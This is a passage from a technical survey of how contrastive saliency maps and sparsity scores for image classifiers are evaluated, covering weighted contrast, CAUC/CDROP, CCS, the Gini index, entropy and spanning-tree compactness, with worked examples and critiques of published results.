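*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) shows a photograph of a zebra and an elephant where ordinary LRP gives both classes the same map, which covers both animals. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) uses gradients to answer questions of the form "Why P, rather than Q?" without altering the image.

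In *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) change the photograph slightly to lower the logit of class P and raise that of class Q while keeping the other logits steady. They then compare the network's feature maps before and after the change. For a photograph of a flamingo, the Grad-CAM maps for "flamingo" and "spoonbill" looked much alike, while the negative part of their map highlighted the head.

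### Weighing several rivals

With more than two classes, one has to decide which rivals to subtract. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, compare three options. Mean contrast subtracts the average map of all other classes, and max contrast subtracts only the map of the strongest rival. Their own proposal, weighted contrast, subtracts every rival's map in proportion to its probability:

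$$\phi^t_{\text{weighted}} = \phi^t - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s\, \phi^s, \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{\exp y_s}{\sum_{k \neq t} \exp y_k}$$

Here $\phi^t$ is the ordinary map for the target class $t$. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph probabilities of 0.6 for "boxer", 0.3 for "bull mastiff" and 0.1 for "tiger cat". In the map for "boxer", "bull mastiff" then has weight 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and "tiger cat" has weight 0.1/0.4 = 0.25.

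| Map | Dog's head | Dog's body | Cat's stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxer alone | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Bull mastiff alone | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Tiger cat alone | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Boxer, mean contrast | 2 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Boxer, max contrast | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Boxer, weighted contrast | 1.5 | 0 | −0.75 |

Max contrast doesn't highlight the stripes because it leaves out the cat class. Mean contrast works in this example, but when there are hundreds of rival classes, their positive and negative values largely cancel out. Wang and Wang found that mean contrast heatmaps looked almost the same as plain Grad-CAM heatmaps for a classifier of 200 bird species.

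Nobody needs to compute all those maps separately. The derivative of the probability $P_t$ is $P_t(1-P_t)$ with respect to its own logit and $-P_tP_s$ with respect to a rival's. A map computed from the probability instead of the logit is therefore

$$\phi^t_P = P_t(1-P_t)\Big(\phi^t - \sum_{s \neq t}\frac{P_s}{1-P_t}\,\phi^s\Big)$$

The fraction equals $\alpha_s$, so this is the weighted contrast multiplied by a constant, and computing it takes a single backward pass. The result holds for methods that are linear in the gradient, such as the input gradient and Grad-CAM without the ReLU.

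Simonyan and colleagues preferred logits to probabilities because the probability of "dog" can rise when other logits fall. A contrastive map, however, is meant to capture this dependence on the other classes.

### What the reproduction confirmed

In the first of two tests, Wang and Wang shifted every pixel of 50,000 ImageNet photographs up or down by a tiny amount, following the sign of the map. Weighted contrast maps raised the target class's probability and the accuracy of nine networks the most. Maps computed from the logit raised the logit without a matching rise in accuracy.

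Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, got the same pattern with their own code, after correcting the printed formula for the nudges and learning from Wang and Wang that the limit on each pixel's change was 0.003, not the printed 0.001. They call the result hardly surprising, since maps made from the probability should do well on a test of the probability. For tiny nudges this nearly follows from calculus, because the gradient of the probability shows which way to move each pixel to raise it.

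The second test is more informative because it changes large parts of the image. Wang and Wang blurred every region with a negative value for a class and measured that class's share of the combined probability of the top two classes. They used only photographs where the second most likely class had a probability above 0.1. The table shows the results for Grad-CAM on birds.

| Class explained | Experiment | Intact image | Logit map | Weighted contrast |
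|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest | Wang and Wang | 0.710 | 0.752 | 0.845 |
| Likeliest | Eriksson and colleagues | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Runner-up | Wang and Wang | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.776 |
| Runner-up | Eriksson and colleagues | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 |

The results are most impressive for the second most probable class, which came out well ahead on average when the regions favouring it were kept. In one example from Wang and Wang, the network gave a seabird a probability of 0.731 of being a northern fulmar and 0.221 of being a black-footed albatross. Blurring the regions where the weighted map for "albatross" was negative raised the albatross probability to 0.835. When they used the plain Grad-CAM map instead, it fell below 0.05.

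The test doesn't show that weighing all the rival classes is better than subtracting a single rival. How two classes split probability between them depends only on the difference between their logits. A plain difference map explains that difference, but neither team included such a map in the blurring test.

Eriksson and colleagues could not reproduce the look of Wang and Wang's heatmaps. Their own had much larger negative areas, presumably because Wang and Wang did not document some of their display choices. They did find a practical use for the maps. In one bird photograph, the map for the most likely class was concentrated on a few spots of background, which suggests that the network was using something other than the bird.

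They also found that the contrast weakens when one class dominates. On photographs where the second most likely class had a probability below 0.1, keeping the positive regions left the most likely class with a share of 0.981 for the logit map and 0.979 for the weighted map. Their most plausible explanation is that the other classes' maps are weaker and cancel one another out, leaving little to subtract. They also mention that the gradient of the probability approaches zero as the probability approaches one, but this shrinks the whole map by the same factor, so it can't change how the map looks.

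So the method adds the least when the network is confident. Unfortunately, this includes confident mistakes, where we would most like to know why the network rejected the correct class.

### Two scores built on a product

Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*, designed scores for contrastive maps specifically. For a class $c$ and one or more rivals $C'$, they delete pixels in the order of the map and track

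$$s(r) = P(c)\,\big(1 - P(C')\big)$$

on the image without its top $r-1$ pixels. This product falls if the target loses probability or the rivals gain it.

The first score, contrastive AUC (CAUC), is the area under this curve, so lower is better. It covers only the $n_\delta$ pixels whose value is at least half the map's maximum, because contrastive maps often contain many zeros in no meaningful order. The second, CDROP, takes the total fall in $s$ after deleting those pixels and divides it by a penalty for marking too many:

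$$\mathrm{CAUC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n_\delta} s(r), \qquad \mathrm{CDROP} = \frac{s(1) - s(n_\delta + 1)}{\log_2\!\big(1 + \max(n_\delta, \tau)/\tau\big)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pixels in the image and $\tau$ is 5% of $n$. A map that marks 5% of the pixels or fewer has a divisor of 1. At 15%, the divisor is 2, which halves the score.

The sparsity penalty can decide which map scores higher. Xie and colleagues use a photograph that a ResNet-50 labels "cello" with probability 0.839 and "violin" with probability 0.021. Their contrastive map for "cello" marks 2,377 pixels and has a CDROP of 0.505, while the ordinary Grad-CAM map marks 12,402 pixels and scores 0.309. If the photograph has the usual 224 by 224 pixels, the divisor for the Grad-CAM map is about 2.57, so its product fell by about 0.79 before the penalty, compared with 0.505 for the contrastive map. Which map is better therefore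 depends on how much one values sparsity. Xie and colleagues justify the penalty's logarithm by how people perceive growing stimuli, not by anything about the network.

The two-stage method first groups classes that the network often confuses, such as cello and violin. It then contrasts the groups with each other, followed by the classes within each group. On 10,000 ImageNet photographs, it beat separate Grad-CAM maps on both scores.

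A test with 120 students also gives some evidence independent of the scores. The students saw heatmaps for two easily confused classes, such as "ambulance" and "police van", and had to match them to the labels. With separate RISE maps, students who had experience training networks were right 45% of the time and beginners 40%, no better than guessing. With the two-stage maps, they were right 83% and 75% of the time. The students could clearly tell these maps apart, but a map that highlighted the red cross on the ambulance could also have been matched correctly, whether or not the network used the cross.

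### Trouble with thresholds and products

Elisha and colleagues object to the threshold in both scores. Transformer maps tend to have few zeros, so a threshold at half the maximum may delete only a small part of what they highlight. A single very bright pixel can have the same effect on any map, because it raises the maximum and pushes everything else below the threshold.

A method's CAUC also depends on the other methods in the comparison, because Xie and colleagues make the areas comparable by using the smallest $n_\delta$ among the maps they compare. In their tables, the two-stage method with Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 has a CAUC of 0.00578 when compared with other ways of contrasting classes, and 0.00311 when compared with other underlying heatmap methods.

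The second objection, according to Elisha and colleagues, is that the product penalises maps when the contrast class starts with a low probability, and gives misleadingly low CAUC values. This objection is confusing because a low CAUC is good, but products do mislead in at least two ways.

One problem is that a map for an unlikely class automatically gets a good score. In the cello photograph, the product for "violin" against "cello" starts at 0.021 × 0.161, or about 0.003, before any pixels are deleted.

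The product also barely reflects where the lost probability goes. Suppose a deletion lowers "boxer" from 0.60 to 0.05. If "bull mastiff" rises from 0.30 to 0.90, the product falls from 0.42 to 0.005. If unrelated classes take over and "bull mastiff" drops to 0.02, the product falls to 0.049. Only the first deletion removed something that favoured one breed over the other, but both look like successes by this score. The differences between the two probabilities after deletion, −0.85 and 0.03, differ clearly between the cases.

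Elisha and colleagues also criticise the Class Deviation Score (CDS) of Wang and colleagues because it doesn't compare the target with a specific rival class. CDS divides the fall in the target's output by a term that grows when the distribution over the other classes changes. A deletion that moves the network's prediction from "boxer" straight to "bull mastiff" is therefore penalised for the shift that a contrastive map should produce.

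### The gap between two probabilities

Elisha and colleagues replace the product with a difference. Their Contrastive Contrastivity Score (CCS) is

$$\mathrm{CCS} = \mathrm{AUC}_\alpha\big[P_a(x_\alpha) - P_b(x_\alpha)\big]$$

Here $a$ is the network's top class and $b$ is its highest-scoring rival from the same family, such as another breed of dog. The map explains $b$ over $a$. The image $x_\alpha$ is the photograph with the map's top fraction $\alpha$ of pixels blacked out, for $\alpha$ from 10% to 90% in steps of 10%. Deleting these pixels should widen the lead of $a$, so a high score is good.

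In an invented example with three steps, "boxer" starts at 0.60 and "bull mastiff" at 0.30, a gap of 0.30. One map correctly marks the features that favour "bull mastiff". The other ranks the wall first and the dog last, and gives no information about how the breeds differ.

| Pixels removed | Correct map: boxer, bull mastiff | Gap | Wall-first map: boxer, bull mastiff | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
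| 10% | 0.70, 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.60, 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.55, 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.65, 0.27 | 0.38 |
| 90% | 0.15, 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.50, 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Average | | 0.36 | | 0.33 |

The correct map scores highest, but only by a small margin. The wall-first map does well because it leaves the dog in place, which keeps the probability of "boxer" high. CCS rewards a high probability as well as contrast. Because the nine deletion steps go up to 90%, most of the score comes from images that have lost much of their content.

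CCS also doesn't subtract the gap on the intact image. This doesn't change how methods rank on the same photographs, because they all start from the same gap, but it makes the absolute values hard to interpret. A score of 0.25 would mean that the gap grew if it started at 0.10 but shrank if it started at 0.60.

The gap can also shrink because a third class gains probability. If the probabilities of "boxer" and "bull mastiff" fall from 0.60 and 0.30 to 0.06 and 0.03, the gap falls from 0.30 to 0.03, although "boxer" is still twice as likely as "bull mastiff". The share that Wang and Wang measured would stay at two thirds, so it seems better for comparing two classes, at least as long as their combined probability isn't negligible.

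### Why a husky and not another dog?

The other three scores of Elisha and colleagues involve groups of at least five classes from the WordNet hierarchy of concepts. They belong to a classification of explanations by whether the user asks about one thing or a comparison, and whether the question concerns a class or a group.

- Class Group Contrastivity (CGC) is for "why a husky and not another dog?". It averages the fall in the probability of "husky" and the mean rise of the other dogs.
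- The Pointwise Group Score (PGS) is for "why a dog?", and measures the mean fall across all dogs.
- The Contrastive Group Score (CGS) is for "why a dog and not a cat?". It averages the mean fall of the dogs and the mean rise of the cats.

All three subtract the starting probabilities, which CCS does not.

Scores were higher on the group questions, PGS and CGS, than on the other two, so Elisha and colleagues conclude that groups are easier to explain than single classes. The formulas are too different for that comparison. The published PGS values also don't fit the formula. The probabilities of five or more classes add up to at most one, so their mean fall can't exceed 0.20, or 20 as a percentage, but the published value for the best method on ResNet-50 is 46.17. Perhaps they summed the group's probabilities instead of averaging them, or scaled the area differently.

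### The winner that came third

Elisha and colleagues tested five heatmap methods for convolutional networks and five for transformers, using four networks and three datasets. Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA), from *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (Barkan, Elisha and colleagues, 2023), performed best throughout on the study's four new scores.

IIA extends Integrated Gradients. At each of ten steps along the path from a blank image to the photograph, it also scales the network's last feature maps up from their minimum in ten steps. It multiplies the feature maps by their gradients at each of the 100 combinations and averages the results. A longer version adds the second-to-last layer, for 1,000 combinations.

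The table shows results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with CAUC in thousandths and CDROP in hundredths. Higher is better for CCS, CDROP and CDS, and lower is better for deletion and CAUC. SHAP is another method that averages gradients over several starting images.

| Method | CCS | Deletion | CAUC | CDROP | CDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIA | 25.07 | 11.41 | 3.16 | 7.85 | 6.24 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.64 | 14.73 | 3.29 | 8.15 | 6.02 |
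| ScoreCAM | 22.10 | 14.59 | 3.22 | 8.40 | 6.11 |
| SHAP | 15.91 | 20.29 | 3.46 | 5.63 | 5.59 |
| Integrated Gradients | 13.48 | 18.45 | 3.35 | 7.54 | 5.95 |

IIA ranks first on every score except CDROP, where it ranks third. Elisha and colleagues call the third place surprising and inconsistent with the method's focused, contrastive maps. They take it as a sign that CDROP is flawed, possibly because it penalises sparse maps.

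The formula penalises maps with many marked pixels, but it also indirectly disadvantages very small maps. Below 5% of the image the divisor stays at 1, so a map that marks 1% gets no credit for being smaller, and because it has fewer pixels to delete, deleting them usually causes a smaller fall. The complaint is therefore fair only if IIA's maps mark less than 5% of the image. If they mark more, IIA may have lost because its brightest pixels did less to separate the classes. Counting the pixels above the threshold would be an easy way to check.

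Leaving IIA aside, CDROP ranks the other four methods in the same order as deletion, CAUC and CDS do, so the rest of the table gives no particular reason to consider CDROP the unreliable score. Only CCS differs, placing Grad-CAM above ScoreCAM and SHAP above Integrated Gradients. This could mean that CCS is wrong or that it measures something the older scores miss. Agreement among the older scores is weak evidence, since they all reward a fall in the target's output.

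The appearance of IIA's maps is an even weaker argument. Many methods have produced convincing maps from networks with random weights, so the fact that IIA's maps look focused and contrastive is no reason to trust them over a score.

Barkan and colleagues include three of the four researchers behind CCS (Barkan, Elisha and Koenigstein). This overlap doesn't invalidate the results, and IIA's lead on ordinary deletion doesn't depend on CCS. But the comparison also wasn't quite even. For Grad-CAM, Elisha and colleagues used Wang and Wang's weighted contrast, which takes all rival classes into account. They adapted methods without a contrastive version, which would include IIA, to explain the plain difference between the two classes that CCS compares. This mismatch could account for some of Grad-CAM's 2.43-point deficit, and running Grad-CAM on the plain difference would show how much.

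Elisha and colleagues report that the trends stayed the same with fills other than black. Because the choice of fill can distort deletion tests, this makes the ranking by CCS more robust, but it can't show whether CCS or CDROP measures contrast better. Deciding that would require photographs in which the feature separating the two classes is known beforehand, so that both scores could be checked against it.

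## Scoring how concentrated a map is: Gini index, entropy and spatial compactness

CDROP mixes contrast with sparsity, so a map can score worse because it marks the wrong pixels or just too many. Several other scores measure concentration alone. Most use every value in the map, so they don't need a threshold. They take little compute, but they can rank the same maps differently, and only one of those below uses the model.

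### Four ways to measure sparsity

Economists use the Gini index to measure how unequally a population shares its wealth. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) applies it to heatmaps, with pixels in place of people. Take the absolute value of each of the $N$ pixels and sort them from the smallest, $c_{(1)}$, to the largest, $c_{(N)}$. The index is

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{c_{(k)}}{\sum_j c_j}\cdot\frac{N-k+\tfrac{1}{2}}{N}$$

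It is 0 for a flat map and $1 - 1/N$ for a map with a single nonzero pixel.

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, use entropy instead. They divide each absolute value by the total to get shares $p_i$, and define the complexity of the map as

$$C = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \ln p_i$$

For complexity, a low value means a sparse map. The score is 0 if one pixel has all the attribution and $\ln N$ if all $N$ pixels have equal attribution. This maximum is 10.8 for a 224 by 224 pixel photograph. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses the same score on tables, where the maximum depends on the number of columns. A complexity of 2 is therefore close to the maximum for a table with eight columns but very low for a photograph.

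*Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère, 2022) scores a map by dividing its highest value by its mean. The score is meant to complement deletion and insertion, which use only the order of the pixels.

If a map marks a share $s$ of the image evenly and leaves the rest at zero, the Gini index is $1-s$, the ratio is $1/s$ and the entropy is $\ln(sN)$. These three scores always agree on such maps. They can disagree when the values are uneven, as in these two maps of four pixels:

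| Map | Gini index | Entropy | Maximum / mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 6 | 0.40 | 1.089 | 2.4 |
| 0, 3, 3, 4 | 0.30 | 1.089 | 1.6 |

The first map has a higher peak, and the second has an empty pixel. These two differences cancel out exactly in the entropy, so both maps have the same entropy, which is about that of a map with three equally bright pixels. The peak counts for more in the other two scores.

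The fourth score, effective complexity, comes from *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (2020). It is the smallest number of top-ranked features one can keep, while the others vary, and still have the model's expected loss stay within a chosen tolerance. Suppose the expected loss is 0.30 if one keeps only the top pixel, 0.04 with the top two and 0.01 with the top three. The effective complexity is then 2 for a tolerance of 0.05 and 3 for 0.02.

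Effective complexity can't be computed for the two maps in the table because it requires a model. A map that ranks the pixels badly requires more of them to keep the loss low, so the score measures faithfulness as well as sparsity. It also depends on the method for varying the other features, much as deletion depends on how the removed pixels are filled in.

### Six axioms from the study of inequality

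*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) compares fifteen measures used in signal processing and sets out six axioms, four of which come from research on the distribution of wealth. The table applies the axioms to the three scores that don't use the model. The Gini column comes from the paper's proofs, and the other two columns come from the formulas above.

| Axiom | Change to the map | What sparsity should do | Gini index | Entropy | Maximum / mean |
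|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | move some value from a brighter pixel to a darker one | fall | yes | yes | no |
| Scaling | multiply every pixel by the same number | stay the same | yes | yes | yes |
| Rising Tide | add the same amount to every pixel | fall | yes | yes | yes |
| Cloning | add an exact copy of the whole map | stay the same | yes | no | yes |
| Bill Gates | keep brightening one pixel | eventually rise | yes | yes | yes |
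| Babies | add black pixels | rise | yes | no | yes |

The Gini index was the only one of the fifteen measures that satisfied all six criteria. The Hoyer measure came second, failing only Cloning. It is based on the ratio between the sum of the values and the square root of the sum of their squares. A count of the elements below a threshold satisfied only Babies. Hurley and Rickard also tested a form of entropy, but it squares the values first, so their result doesn't apply to the score of Bhatt and colleagues.

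The ratio fails the Robin Hood criterion because it does not depend on how the rest of the total is distributed among the pixels below the peak. Moving 1 from the third pixel of (0, 1, 3, 6) to the first gives (1, 1, 2, 6). The Gini index falls from 0.50 to 0.40, but the ratio stays at 2.4.

Hurley and Rickard call Cloning somewhat controversial. It matters for heatmaps, though, since enlarging a coarse map is close to cloning it. To stretch a 7 by 7 map to 224 by 224 pixels, the simplest method copies each cell 1,024 times. This leaves the Gini index unchanged but adds $\ln 1024 = 6.9$ to the entropy, more than half of the whole range. Entropy therefore puts Grad-CAM at a disadvantage against methods that work pixel by pixel, and the Gini index doesn't. (Most software interpolates between cells instead of copying them, so the real numbers differ somewhat.)

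The axioms are a good reason to measure concentration with the Gini index, but they give no reason to think that a concentrated map is a better explanation.

### Signs, rescaling and shuffling

Many methods give some pixels negative values, and one has to decide how to treat them before computing a score. The table shows three common treatments of the map (−3, −3, 0, 4). Min-max rescaling subtracts the lowest value and divides by the new maximum, so the map runs from 0 to 1.

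| Treatment | Resulting map | Gini index | Entropy | Maximum / mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute values | 3, 3, 0, 4 | 0.30 | 1.089 | 1.6 |
| Negative values set to zero | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 0.75 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Min-max rescaling | 0, 0, 0.43, 1 | 0.60 | 0.611 | 2.8 |

Setting negative values to zero makes this map as sparse as a four-pixel map can be. Grad-CAM does this with a ReLU as its last step, so part of its maps' sparsity may come from that step. A fair comparison with a signed method would treat negative values the same way in both maps.

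Averaging signed maps can instead raise their entropy. Bhatt and colleagues point out that (−1, 0) and (0, 1) both have the lowest possible entropy, while their average, (−0.5, 0.5), has the highest. They designed two ways of combining maps that avoid this by searching for a low-entropy mixture, and the search doesn't use the model either.

Rescaling can change the scores even when a map has no negative values. Dividing by the maximum doesn't, since all three scores satisfy Scaling. Quantus, a software toolkit for scoring explanations, takes absolute values and divides by the maximum by default. Gomez and colleagues use min-max rescaling, which also subtracts the lowest value. This turns (1, 1, 2, 6) into (0, 0, 0.2, 1) and raises its ratio from 2.4 to 3.33, while the ratio for (0, 3, 3, 4) stays at 1.6 because that map already contains a zero. Both maps have an entropy of 1.089 before rescaling,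 but afterward the first map's entropy is 0.45 and the second's is unchanged.

Min-max rescaling can make an almost flat map look perfectly focused. The map (100, 100, 100, 101) has a ratio of 1.007, but rescaling turns it into (0, 0, 0, 1), which has a ratio of 4, the highest possible for four pixels. The rescaled ratio fails two more axioms. Adding the same positive constant to every pixel (a "rising tide") should lower the score but leaves it unchanged. Adding a black pixel should raise the score, but adding one to (1, 1, 2, 6) lowers it from 3.33 to 3. Sparsity scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if the maps were prepared in the same way.

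Shuffling a map's pixels does not change its Gini index, entropy or ratio, because none of the three formulas uses a pixel's position. Hurley and Rickard require this of any sparsity measure before they get to their six axioms. If we took a Grad-CAM map with a blob on the boxer's face and scattered its pixels at random over the photograph, the result would look like static but have the same three scores. Effective complexity would probably change, because different parts of the image would be removed from the model's input.

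### Compactness from a spanning tree

Mesgari, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Compactness as a Complementary Criterion for Explanation Quality*, designed a score that does depend on where the pixels are. It works as follows:

1. Take absolute values and keep the brightest fifth of the pixels, which is about 10,035 in an image of 224 by 224.
2. Link each of these pixels to its 500 nearest neighbours among them. The length of a link is the straight-line distance.
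3. Find the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the pixels with the smallest total length $L_T$.
4. Compute cohesion, the number of pixels $|V|$ divided by $L_T$. It is high if most pixels have a close neighbour.
5. Draw the convex hull, the outline that a rubber band would take around the pixels, and measure its area $A$.
6. Multiply cohesion by $1/\sqrt{A}$ and by the image's diagonal.

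$$\text{MST-C} = \frac{|V|}{L_T}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{A}}\cdot\sqrt{h^2+w^2}$$

Here $h$ and $w$ are the height and width of the image, and a high score means a compact map. The table shows the score without the diagonal for three arrangements of eight bright pixels, all with the same Gini index.

| Arrangement | Tree length | Hull area | Cohesion / √area |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block, 2 by 4 | 7 | 3 | 0.66 |
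| Two blocks of 2 by 2, nine pixels apart | 15 | 11 | 0.16 |
| Eight pixels in two rows, five pixels apart | 35 | 75 | 0.03 |

The second row shows that a faithful map can score poorly. If a photograph contains two dogs and the network uses both, a faithful map has two separate patches, and the score drops because the hull also includes the empty space between them.

Mesgari and colleagues scored 250 photographs from PASCAL VOC, a dataset of everyday scenes with 20 kinds of object. Some of their averages are below. The LRP variant spreads relevance evenly in the network's first layer.

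| Method | ResNet-34 | VGG-16 | Tree length, ResNet-34 | √hull area, ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 265 | 198 | 10,052 | 124 |
| LRP variant | 145 | 140 | 10,873 | 203 |
| SHAP | 116 | 118 | 12,470 | 220 |
| Integrated Gradients | 116 | 118 | 12,463 | 220 |

(They label the last column as the area, but the numbers only make sense as its square root. The printed scores are also 100 times what the formula gives.)

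The compactness score usually agreed with the Gini index, with correlations of up to 0.85. In one pair of maps, however, the map with the higher Gini index (0.88 against 0.83) was clearly less compact (122 against 148). Effective complexity could hardly distinguish the maps in another pair, with values of 50,172 and 50,176, because nearly all of the image's 50,176 pixels counted in both.

### How much comes from enlarging a small grid?

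Grad-CAM's score on the ResNet is 2.3 times that of Integrated Gradients. The hull accounts for a factor of about 1.8 and the tree for a factor of about 1.2. But the Grad-CAM map starts as a grid, typically 7 by 7 cells, and enlarging it smoothly makes neighbouring pixels nearly equal. The brightest fifth of the pixels then forms a few solid patches, regardless of where the bright cells are.

In a solid patch, each new pixel adds a link of length 1, so the shortest possible tree for 10,035 pixels is 10,034 long. Grad-CAM's average is 10,052. Almost any smoothly enlarged map would come close to this minimum, even one made from random numbers. If its patches reached all four corners of the image, such a map would still score about 140, higher than Integrated Gradients or SHAP.

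The hull is harder to interpret. Part of the difference probably reflects a real focus on one region, since enlargement alone doesn't put the bright cells next to each other. But the hull depends entirely on the outermost pixels. A solid disc covering a fifth of the image would score about 317, and moving four of its pixels to the corners would lower this to about 137. Integrated Gradients has many isolated bright pixels, and smoothing would remove most of them, so enlargement probably explains some of the hull factor too.

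In one of two tests of this, Mesgari and colleagues resized every method's VGG-16 maps to resolutions from 16 by 16 up to 512 by 512. The ranking barely changed, though the gap between the most and least compact methods narrowed at high resolution. This suggests that the original grid size doesn't fully explain the ranking. But the test isn't conclusive, because a noisy map can keep much of its noise when shrunk if the software samples pixels instead of averaging them.

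In the other test, they kept the method fixed and varied the coarseness. They used a version of LRP that spreads relevance evenly in the lowest layers of VGG-16, and increased the number of layers treated this way. The score peaked at 308 with ten such layers, higher than any Grad-CAM score in the resizing test and close to the 317 of a plain disc. They thought the maps looked best with about one such layer, and concluded that the score seems to favour blobs.

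The most direct test would be to average each Integrated Gradients map down to 7 by 7 cells, enlarge it the same way as Grad-CAM, and score it again. Any remaining gap would be due to where the two methods' highlights fall.

The number of pixels must have differed between the ResNet's Grad-CAM maps, although Mesgari and colleagues describe it as constant. The tree lengths for these maps average 10,052, with a standard deviation of 3,066. If every tree joined 10,035 pixels, none could be shorter than 10,034, and lengths with such a low average could not vary that much. Smaller sets of pixels tend to have smaller hulls, so the differences in pixel number could have affected Grad-CAM's average.

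### Is a sparser map a better one?

Many researchers prefer sparse maps. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) argues that a map should be as sparse as possible so that people can easily see the important features. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) also associates higher sparsity with explanations that are easier to understand. *GANMEX* (Shih, Tien and Karnin, 2021), which generates better reference images for methods such as Integrated Gradients, cites sparseness as part of the evidence that its maps outperform others.

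A map can get a nearly perfect concentration score even if it contains no information from the photograph or the network. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a map with one randomly chosen pixel set to 1 and all others set to 0 has a Gini index of 0.99998, an entropy of 0 and a maximum-to-mean ratio of 50,176. The highest ratio that Gomez and colleagues measured for a real attribution method was 16.

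Squaring the values in any real map also makes it sparser. For example, (1, 1, 2, 6) becomes (1, 1, 4, 36), which raises the Gini index from 0.40 to 0.64. The pixels stay in the same order, so the deletion and insertion scores don't change, and the new map contains no more information about the model than the old one.

Sparsity scores are more useful for comparing different networks under the same heatmap method. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* uses the Gini index this way to compare networks trained differently. A difference in the index then comes from the networks, but it doesn't show that either map is faithful.

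A map can also score low on sparsity because the region it shows is large. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, studied classifiers of satellite and aerial images, which often have no background in the usual sense. One of their images is almost entirely forest. The occlusion method, which covers parts of the image one at a time and records the fall in the model's output, produced a map that highlighted the forest evenly and had a Gini index of 0.08. The LRP map highlighted a small area and had an index of 0.47. Klotz and colleagues consider the LRP map compact but misleading.

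A map that marks a share $s$ of the image evenly always has a Gini index of $1-s$. A perfect map of a forest covering 95% of the image therefore gets 0.05, while a perfect map of a ship covering 2% gets 0.98. This means that the average Gini index over a dataset partly measures how large the objects are.

It is less certain that the occlusion map is the better explanation. Klotz and colleagues show that occlusion works badly when a class fills the image, because covering one patch leaves plenty of the class visible. In one of their examples, blacking out part of a field raised the probability of "agricultural land" from 0.90 to 0.99. An even map could mean that the whole forest matters equally, or that no single patch made much difference. Deleting the area that LRP highlighted would have helped to decide between the two maps, though that test too is weak when the rest of the image shows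 the same class.

### Readability and correctness

Defenders of sparsity scores can reply that the scores were never meant to measure correctness. Bhatt and colleagues define complexity and faithfulness separately, and say that a map in which every feature counts equally is complex even if it is faithful. Mesgari and colleagues describe their compactness score as entirely unrelated to correctness. They found that it did not correlate consistently with either a deletion test or overlap with the labelled object.

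This reply answers the objection that the one-pixel map raises to using the scores for readability. It also means that sparsity can't count as evidence that one method explains a network better than another, though Shih and colleagues use it that way.

There is surprisingly little evidence linking these scores to readability. Mesgari and colleagues didn't run a user study, and Gomez and colleagues leave the question of how much sparsity matters to people for future experiments. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) cautions that entropy may not match what people think of as complex. For example, the evenly highlighted map of the forest is easy to read despite its Gini index of 0.08.

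*What Makes a Good Explanation?* also describes an older view of complexity as visual clarity, under which Guided Backpropagation does better than the plain gradient. But Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly depend on the class, so a very readable map can be useless for explaining a class.

### Tight maps of a signing hand

A study of sign language found that the tighter maps were less faithful. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, trained a small network to recognise 38 hand signs and explained its predictions with Grad-CAM and its relative Grad-CAM++. The Grad-CAM++ maps fit closely around the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps cover the whole hand and a little beyond. On 200 test images, Grad-CAM did better on all four measures of faithfulness:

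| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Average drop (lower is better) | Confidence increased (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 | 53.7% | 7.5% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 | 97.4% | 0.5% |
| Random order | 0.211 | 0.605 | – | – |

The last two measures use the photograph multiplied by the map, which keeps areas visible where the map is bright and turns them black where it is dark. Average drop is the percentage by which the predicted class's probability falls from its original value, and the last column gives the share of images for which the probability rises.

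Ahmed and Syfullah attribute Grad-CAM's lead to sparsity. They think the network uses the whole hand, so a map restricted to the fingers leaves out evidence. The average drop results fit this explanation, but average drop is biased against concentrated maps, because a map that is dark almost everywhere blacks out almost the whole photograph. The one-pixel map would score very badly even if it had picked the most important pixel.

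Deletion and insertion don't have this bias, since they use only the order of the pixels. Grad-CAM's lead on these two metrics is therefore better evidence, but tightness itself can't be the cause, because squaring the Grad-CAM maps would make them tighter without changing either score. Grad-CAM++ must have ranked the pixels less well, perhaps because it didn't place the rest of the hand above the background. Ahmed and Syfullah also judged sparsity by eye, so there is no Gini index to compare with the size of Grad-CAM's lead.

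Gomez and colleagues computed both kinds of map for a ResNet-50 that classifies photographs of 200 bird species. Grad-CAM++ was again the sparser method, with a maximum-to-mean ratio of 6.73 against 5.28, but this time it also had better deletion (0.016 against 0.029) and insertion (0.21 against 0.16) scores. The sparser maps were therefore less faithful for hand signs but more faithful for birds, so sparsity did not predict which method was more faithful.

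### How sparsity affects other scores

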